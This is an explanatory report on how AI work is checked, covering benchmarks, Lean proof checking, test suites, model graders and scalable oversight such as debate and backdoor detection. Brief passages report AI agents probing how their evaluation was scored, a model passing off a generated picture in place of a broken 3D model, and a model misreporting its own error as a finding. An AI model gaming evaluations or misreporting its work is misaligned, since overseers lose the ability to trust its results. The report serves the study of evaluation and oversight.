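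In *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of documents, including legal files, financial reports and code. They had 97 graduates and students write 503 multiple-choice questions about documents the writers had read or used. Then 24 experts tried to answer the questions. They could use a search function and could give up after 15 minutes. The experts got 53.7% right, and OpenAI's o1-preview got 57.7%.

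The human score is a baseline for searching an unfamiliar document in a hurry, so o1-preview's higher score isn't evidence that it understood long documents better than the experts did. The median document had 54,000 words, which take nearly four hours to read, and a person can read only about a fifteenth of that in 15 minutes. On questions about several academic papers, the experts scored 22%, less than the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because many of them gave up. The designers also sent back any question that an expert answered correctly within three minutes, which removed many of the experts' quick successes.

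It is also weak evidence about whether the answer key is right. To check the key, the experts looked at the official answer and its evidence after attempting the question themselves. A later check of 70 questions found 68 completely correct, an error rate of about 3%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Reviewers earned a flat 25 yuan per question, compared with 100 to 200 for writing one that passed, so they had little reason to spend hours on a difficult document. Writers were instructed to avoid questions that require counting large numbers of things, which models did badly on in the Oolong test.

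Models can do some of the work of writing an answer key. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 questions in English and Chinese about real documents of up to about 256,000 tokens. Five leading models drafted the questions and answers, and people corrected them. Reviewers first checked every item in an answer, then looked through five models' answers for missing items.

To test this approach, the designers had people alone, models alone, and people and models together make questions for 50 documents. People alone took much longer as the documents grew, while the time for the joint method rose slowly. Three experts then rated the quality of the questions and answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The joint method averaged 0.961, people alone 0.948 and models alone 0.896. The gap between the first two is small compared with the variation among questions, so it may be due to chance.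 But people alone got the lowest ratings for the correctness of their answers, because they left things out. Models typically erred by inventing items.

The joint method can't fix an omission if all the models and people miss the item. The item then stays out of the key, and a better model that finds it loses marks. The key may also favor the models that helped to write it. The top four of the 46 models tested were all among the five that had drafted the questions. They were also among the strongest models available, so this isn't proof of bias, but a key that none of the leading models had worked on would be worth having.

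In the fifth method, a program calculates the answer. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,316 questions about collections of documents totaling up to 10 million tokens. One question is which companies had higher basic than diluted earnings per share. For two of the benchmark's four parts, three models extracted the relevant figures from each document several times, and software kept a figure only if a clear majority agreed. The figures for the other two parts came from already structured sources. The software put the figures into a table, and another model translated each question into a database query, which gave the answer. The tested models had to work from the original documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2% on collections of about 128,000 tokens and 50.7% on those of about a million.

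The resulting answers can still be wrong, although Lu and colleagues describe them as 100% accurate. The query always returns the right result for the table, but the table could contain a wrong figure, or the model could have misunderstood the question when translating it into a query. The designers also discarded any document on which the three models disagreed, and these were probably the hardest to read. The method suits questions about figures, but a database query couldn't reveal whether two contracts conflict unless someone had already turned their clauses into data.

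### How reliable are human judges?

Lu and colleagues also had people check a sample of 1,000 extracted records from each of the two parts that relied on models. The checkers agreed with the models 94.1% of the time in one part and 99.0% in the other. Other people then reviewed the disagreements and sided with the models every time. If the reviewers were right, every error the first checkers reported was a false alarm. The procedure could not detect model errors that the first checkers had missed.

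Agreement between people is often the only evidence of how reliable they are. For NoCha, new readers of six of the books judged 152 claims and agreed with the original labels on 148, or 97.4%. These were claims about definite events and characters, and the readers knew the books. For the quality ratings in LongBench Pro, which called for more judgment, the three experts' agreement was 0.76 on a measure called Fleiss' kappa:

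κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is how often two judges agree, and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.76 would mean the judges agreed 88% of the time. Researchers usually consider that good, but it would still limit a benchmark that depends on such ratings, because a difference of two or three points between models is small compared with the disagreement between judges.

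High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two tired reviewers can both miss the same clause on page 900. The audit of Humanity's Last Exam had a different problem. Its reviewers left the answers to more than a quarter of the questions unsettled. More hours of work from the same people may not help in such cases.

### Checking a counterexample and a proof

The effort needed to check a model's work can vary greatly within one field. Two of the most famous AI results in mathematics in 2026 each disproved a well-known conjecture. Anyone who knows basic algebra can check the main part of one, while checking the other required specialists.

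The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by means of polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this quantity is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the map can always be undone, so no two inputs give the same output. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable. It takes three numbers and returns three numbers, the last of which is

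2*z*₁ − 3*z*₁²*z*₂ − *z*₁³*z*₃

For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The other two formulas give −1/4 and 0, so the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) give the same output, so the map can't be undone. The remaining step, confirming that the determinant is always −2, is a longer but routine calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the example with proof-checking software on the day of the announcement, and others did so independently.

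Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, called verification of the counterexample "extremely quick" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Finding the counterexample was harder because about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel out, too many to expect a brute-force search to succeed.

Tao's post is mostly about why the example works, which the quick check doesn't explain. The basic idea is to multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. The hard part is restricting this multiplication to three dimensions while satisfying the conjecture's conditions. Tao could verify that one such restriction works but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

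The other result concerns Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than *n*. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed *ε* greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+*ε*) such pairs.

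This is also a counterexample, but nobody can check it by plugging in numbers, so checking it means following the argument. In a simplified version of the proof, *ε* is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the number of points *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for the factor *n*^*ε* to reach 2. The mathematician Will Sawin later raised *ε* to 0.014. The factor then reaches 2 at about 3 × 10²¹ points, which is still far too many to draw.

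Erdős's best example was a square grid, scaled so that many of its points lie one unit apart. The AI proof instead uses points from more complicated number systems. These contain very many numbers of length exactly 1, and adding one of them to a point gives another point one unit away. Known theorems guarantee an infinite sequence of such systems in which the count of these numbers grows fast enough to beat Erdős's bound. A checker therefore needs to know both the geometry problem and a good deal of algebraic number theory.

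Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the model's proof first, according to Computational Complexity's *OpenAI produces a counterexample to the Erdos conjecture* (2026). Nine outside mathematicians then published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their proof takes about four pages, not counting the theorems it relies on. They found that the model's argument was harder than it needed to be. It controlled the behavior of several prime numbers, but Sawin noticed that one was enough. They also could not tell why the model had chosen one kind of number system when a slightly simpler one would have worked.

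OpenAI asked for this paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. That doesn't weaken the proof, which any specialist can now read. Outsiders have less evidence about how the model found it. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought and a rewritten proof, but not the original output. Alon and colleagues say that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt and people then improved the presentation with Codex.

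Rewriting the proof checked it and also helped mathematicians understand it. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, asks of any AI proof whether it has taught mathematicians something new about the problem. His answer here, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, was a "moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory has more to offer this area than people had suspected. Bloom, Sawin and others soon used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture, which they could do only because they understood the argument and didn't just know it was correct.

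### Is solving a problem only a proxy?

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They object to AI companies using open problems as a benchmark, and argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

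Liu Jia sets out the Fields medallists' reasoning in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (刘, 2026). Solving a famous problem used to be a good marker of progress because the solver had usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until it could go into a textbook, sometimes decades later. A company that optimizes for the number of solved problems can get the solutions without this work. The medallists complain that some AI results were rushed out, leaving no time to identify the new ideas or cite earlier research properly. They also worry about students, who work on problems largely to develop research skills. They accept that AI can solve important open problems and could speed up real understanding.

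More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Tim Gowers, one medallist who didn't sign, had helped to check the unit distance proof and published his reasons on his blog. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two other replies.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the standard for understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. Nguyen sees a machine-made proof that software has verified as one more tool of this kind. If famous problems turn out to be easy for a computer, he would count that as a discovery in itself.

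Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have long hired and promoted people by counting their papers. He finds it odd to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to call for changes in how mathematicians judge each other. He also questions the assumption that AI's abilities will stop at proving theorems.

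Nguyen is right that mathematicians can build on a result without understanding its proof. His argument answers the worry about students less well, since someone has to learn enough to decide which results are worth building on. Doğan's point about incentives seems correct, and it is consistent with everything in the medallists' statement. The dispute is about whether a solution is worth much to anyone else before people have worked through it, and it doesn't weaken the solution as evidence that a model can solve problems.

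The amount of checking is already growing. Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told Jeong (정, 2026) in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* that many more papers now come from people without mathematical training who have used a language model to find a counterexample to a small problem. He said these people often don't understand the content themselves, and that their papers are very unpleasant to read.

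## Can machines check what people cannot?

Machines can take over much of this checking. Proof assistants are the most reliable, but they work only on claims written in a formal language. Test suites can check any program that runs, but only on the inputs they include. Language models can grade almost any kind of answer, including a legal summary or medical advice, but they make the most mistakes.

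### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. People usually write short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and the software works out the detailed steps. It then passes the complete proof to a small program called the kernel, which checks it. As Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, the system's soundness doesn't depend on the tactics. A faulty tactic can fail to find a proof, but if it produces a bad one, the kernel should reject it.

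The kernel checks that every step follows one of a few fixed rules. One rule is that a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A together make a proof of B. The kernel compares the two A's and rejects the step if they differ. To prove that some whole number added to itself makes 4, the author supplies the number 2, and the kernel works out 2 + 2. A proof can contain millions of such steps, and no person has to read them.

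This checking can now quickly follow a discovery. OpenAI's models finished a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 18, 2026, and had a Lean version the next day, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). The 1991 conjecture limits how long waves can stay sharply focused and implies two other famous conjectures in every dimension.

The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem:

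∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. But Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author also required *a* to be more than 0 and less than 1, no whole number would qualify. The statement would then be true only because it covered no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

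An expert can usually spot such mistakes in a few lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem says. The Xena Project's blogger hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

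Lean has a tool that addresses part of this problem, though a person still has to write the right statement. The person puts the intended statement in a trusted file, and the tool replays the proof and checks that it proves exactly that statement. Lean recommends this when someone might have a strong incentive to cheat, such as in competitions with large prizes.

### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

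OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems and found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. At the time, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena Project later found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code left out the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it covered more.

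Three papers had to be withdrawn because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. This is what one would hope for, but about 60% of the papers lacked Lean code, so three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in five.

Small websites have the same problem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Xena Project's tests to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

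The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also from October 2026, shows how a gap like this can be harmless. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. OpenAI's algorithm takes

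2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

steps, leaving out a factor that grows much more slowly. The exponent per variable is roughly log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks toward zero and so eventually falls below any fixed *c*. It shrinks very slowly. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, it is 0.66 when log *n* is 100 and still 0.13 when log *n* is 10,000, so the result is no help with 3-SAT problems of any practical size.

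According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the company's paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but the exact running time depends on the written argument. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and three leading complexity theorists agreed to study OpenAI's proof.

Anthropic released its own refutation. According to the company's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean proof, and other instances of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed version. This was less circular than the headline suggests, because Lean's kernel checked the logic. The models' judgment matters in deciding whether the formal and printed versions agree.

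A Lean proof can be valid even when the argument it was meant to translate is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Instead of translating this error, the model found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and used them to write a valid Lean proof. Someone who knew only that the translation compiled might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

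Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean establishes the theorem. They also prove that translating ambiguous mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so a specialist can still compare one paper with its Lean code. But it means a teacher or journal that wants to grade the written argument can't just check that the Lean version compiles.

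Some mathematics is also awkward to put into Lean. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a proof that relies on the fact that a computer can combine some strings of bits quickly. This fact is so obvious that the blog's author didn't mention it when he first explained the proof, but it is very complicated to formalize. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a much harder result in the same area, so he added that readers might want to ignore the post.

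### Proofs about software

The same approach works for programs, since "this program never crashes" is also a mathematical statement. Proving security properties of software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude did this for 123 open-source libraries.

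The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal statements about every possible input up to 64 megabytes, then proved them. Testing could not cover all those inputs, since a fuzzer that tried a billion a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to get through every input of 12 bytes.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A typical program has 18,000 machine instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

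EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, so a function that none of these calls reaches could still contain a bug. The proofs also apply only to code compiled for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of the processor and Linux. Most laptops and servers use other processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions.

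A proof that software never crashes is also much weaker than a proof that it gives the right result. An image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could still be proved never to crash. Claude proved more than this for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, by showing that the code follows the published standard. Most software has no standard that precise, and writing one may take more human judgment than proving that the code meets it.

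### What passing the tests means

Automated tests need only example inputs and expected results, not a formal specification. SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, uses two sets of them. As Epoch AI explains, one set fails on the original code and should pass after the repair, while the other already passes and should keep passing. Within the behavior the tests cover, the first set checks that the problem is fixed and the second checks that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

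METR (2026) studied whether the people who maintain this software would accept repairs that pass. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs and 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which came from a model. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

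Even after this adjustment, acceptance was 24 percentage points lower than the automated score, and about half of the repairs that passed the tests would have been rejected. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke existing code or didn't fix the problem. The models got no feedback, and one round might resolve the style complaints, so METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on the models' ability.

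The models' acceptance rate also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than their benchmark scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR looked only at models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a widening gap. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better.

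One response to weak tests is to add more tests. *UTBoost* (Yu et al., 2025) used a language model to generate extra tests for SWE-bench and found 345 repairs that the original tests had wrongly passed. Correcting these affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Extra tests help catch incorrect code, but they won't catch a confusing variable name.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. In early 2026, it audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, found flaws in at least 59.4% of them, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the full 500, above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. METR found only one such case among 27 issues it checked, but it hadn't selected them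 for being hard to pass.

### When a model does the marking

Developers can use a language model to try to judge whether a legal summary is any good, which a test suite can't do. They usually give the model a reference answer, a rubric (a list of criteria with points), or two answers to choose between.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025) uses rubrics. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with negative points for harmful content, and

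score = points from criteria met / total of all positive points

An answer might earn 8 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 5 for explaining why, but lose 6 for recommending a dangerous dose. If those are all the criteria, it scores (8 + 5 − 6) / 13, or 54%. GPT-4.1 decided whether answers met each criterion, and its decisions matched physicians' with an average F1 of 0.71. In five of seven subject areas, it agreed with the physicians better than the average physician did, though this reflects how often physicians disagree as much as how good the model is.

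*GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), also from OpenAI, compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Experts choose the better of two pieces of work. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (71%). But differences in taste between experts tend to average out when many of them take part, while a single grading model will repeat the same bias in every comparison.

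Length is one such bias. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues had a model compare the answers GPT-4 Turbo usually gives with those it gives when told to be concise or wordy. The concise answers won 22.9% of their comparisons, and the wordy ones won 64.3%. A statistical correction for length reduced this gap from 41 points to about 10.

Judges also favor text they find predictable. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka and colleagues found that models rated such text higher than people did, whether or not the models had written it. This could explain part of their preference for their own answers. But a strong model's answers are often better, so preferring them isn't always a mistake. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified preference from bias. Stronger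 models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, but when a strong model was wrong, it still tended to prefer its own answer.

The most serious problem comes when the grader couldn't have solved the task itself. *JudgeBench* (Tan et al., 2024) contains difficult pairs of answers, one objectively right and the other wrong. GPT-4o picked the right one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, got about 75%.

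In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with answers and then mark 1,200 responses from various models. Model graders agreed with the professionals much less on questions the graders themselves got wrong. Giving the graders a correct answer written by a person raised agreement a lot. A small model given a good reference answer agreed with the professionals more than GPT-4o did when GPT-4o had to write its own reference answer. Model graders are therefore quite useful for marking many answers once an expert has solved the question, but much less useful before anyone has solved it.

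Errors by the grader can also change which model wins. If a model is right with probability *a*, and the grader passes a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the expected score is

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose a grader passes 95% of right answers. Model A is right 70% of the time, and the grader passes 30% of its wrong answers, so A scores 75.5%. Model B is right 60% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing and the grader passes half of them, so B scores 77% and ranks above A.

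### Helping people to judge

Models can make human graders' work easier instead of replacing them. One method splits the work into parts small enough for a person to check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarize short passages, then to summarize the summaries until it had covered a whole book. A person could judge one step without reading the rest. About 5% of the book summaries were as good as those written by people. But the first step can lose details that matter only in combination, such as the three clauses in the lawyer's file.

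The tasks in *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) divide more naturally into smaller parts. Models must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and rubrics divide this work into 8,316 small requirements, such as whether the code uses the right setting in an experiment. An expert could take tens of hours to mark one attempt. OpenAI's o3-mini marked attempts for about $66 each, with an F1 of 0.83 against human marks.

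Another method is to require citations, so the reader knows where to look. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang checked the answers of four AI search engines. Only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. People also tended to rate answers with worse citations as more useful. Those systems are old, but the lesson still applies to graders, because a page number makes an answer look trustworthy even when nobody checks the page.

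Models can also write critiques that point out possible mistakes. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that these critiques helped people notice about 50% more flaws in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to review code, partly by having people plant bugs for it to find. It caught more of the planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

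In a debate, two models argue opposing sides and a person judges. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) with questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Each debater defended one of two answers and could quote from the story, and software checked that the quotes were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

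These judges lacked the text but could easily understand a quote from it, which is close to the lawyer's situation. If one model's answer is that the file contains no contradictions, another can win the debate by quoting three pages that show one. Debate has worked less well when the judge already has the text or when the difficulty is in the reasoning. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that when only the debaters could see the text, debate led to more accurate answers than letting the judge answer alone. On other tasks, including mathematics, the results were mixed. An earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which people wrote short arguments for both sides, found no benefit on hard reading questions.

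Advice from a single model can be worse than no help. Khan and colleagues also tried giving the judge one adviser, a model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges became less accurate when this adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. A critique or a set of citations from one model resembles the single adviser more than a debate.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured what happens as the gap between the overseer and the model grows. It expresses the gap in Elo points, the system for ranking chess players, in which a player who is *D* points weaker should win with probability

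1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

At a gap of 400 points, that is about 9%. At this gap in general ability, overseers succeeded 51.7% of the time in debates, 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about detecting liars, and 10.0% in finding backdoors hidden in code. Larger gaps lowered these rates further. Debate had the highest rate, but a method that works about half the time is a poor basis for trusting an answer. The results also come from games between particular models, so the exact rates may not apply to people judging much stronger models.

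### Who checks the checker?

Even the strongest graders have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and applying 3*n* + 1 to odd ones. Lean accepted the proof because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof also passed an independent checker, nanoda, through an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug about a week earlier, but the version in use was out of date. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

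Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares independent checking to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He knows of no case where a second checker caught an error that the first had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs, which is harder than needing one. This reply seems stronger the more people keep both checkers up to date, since the current version of nanoda no longer had its bug.

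Lean's developers have since proved a checker correct. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) describes this checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the verification is still partly circular, and the proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A second version, written in Rust, protects against bugs in the software that runs the first. Lean users can now run several checkers with one command. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, recounts that people turned to con-leche to check the Riemann hypothesis proof. He hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

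Nobody can prove a model grader correct in this way, but people can measure its errors on a sample that they mark themselves. If they know *s* and *f*, they can turn the earlier formula around to estimate a model's true accuracy:

*a* = (score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For model A, this gives (0.755 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or the correct 70%. Applying the same *f* of 30% to model B gives 72% instead of the correct 60%, because the grader accepts B's wrong answers more often than A's. The sample therefore has to include answers from each model being compared, and people need to repeat the check for each new model.

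Adding more model graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If two graders each pass 10% of wrong answers, only 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% still do when their errors are the same. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved, and that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Using graders from different companies is sensible, but it may protect less than it seems to.

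People can test a grader by planting errors in the work it checks, as in OpenAI's code-review experiment, which used planted bugs. This works even when nobody has checked the rest of the work, but it only measures how well the grader catches the kinds of error that people thought to plant. To measure how well it catches other kinds, someone has to know the right answer.

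## Does a high score mean a model can do the work?

Even with a perfect grader, a score only describes how a model did on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether they can trust the model with the lawyer's contracts. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. For example, mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, so the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* warns that the exam is almost no help in choosing a model for project management or customer service.

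Outsiders often can't judge a test's quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI looked at eight benchmarks in October. It verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

### Scores that are too high

A model's training text may include the test questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for this by writing 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school math problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and the models most likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to fall the most. The leading models of the time showed little sign of contamination. Contamination therefore affected some GSM8K scores, but far too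 little to explain most of the progress on the test.

Developers can also raise a score without a leak, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions there before it released Llama 4. If all 27 versions were equally good, publishing only the best score would raise the expected result by about two standard errors.

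Training on questions that resemble the test is harder to classify. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares it to preparing a high school student for the SAT. The student may well learn some mathematics, but their score rises more than their general ability.

Models can also cheat, meaning that they get credit without doing the task as intended, and this can change a ranking. If one model completes 60 of 100 tasks honestly and gets credit for another 10 by cheating, it scores 70% and ranks above a model that never cheats and completes 65. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to find out how their evaluation was scored, according to METR's investigation the following month.

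Cheating can be easy to miss. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a freelance project that required a 3D model of a bathroom and pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model and a good-looking picture from an image generator. A judge who looked only at the picture would have rated the work far too highly.

Even a genuine score can mislead if the test checks only part of the job. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests on 38% of a set of software tasks, give or take 19 points. METR then reviewed some of the model's submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. In a later METR study, software maintainers judged about half of the repairs that passed the tests good enough to accept. This suggests improvement, although the tasks and reviewers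 were different.

### Scores that are too low

Researchers call getting the best performance out of a model "elicitation". Poor elicitation can make a strong model look weak. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one ARC-AGI-3 setup and 99.9% on another.

A token limit can have a similar effect. If a model would be right 80% of the time with enough tokens but runs out in 22% of its attempts, it scores about 62%. The 22% figure comes from Hong and colleagues, who asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. It mistakenly set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

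Refusals also lower scores. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, but their developers' safety filters sometimes blocked tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Gemini 4 Neon led in biology, probably because its competitors refused more often.

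Kan and colleagues therefore published a second ranking without those three fields. That ranking also gives partial credit in law and finance, so comparing it with the first doesn't isolate the effect of refusals. Which ranking is better depends on the reader's purpose. A biologist gets no help from a model that refuses, but someone assessing how dangerous a model could be needs to know what it can do without the filter.

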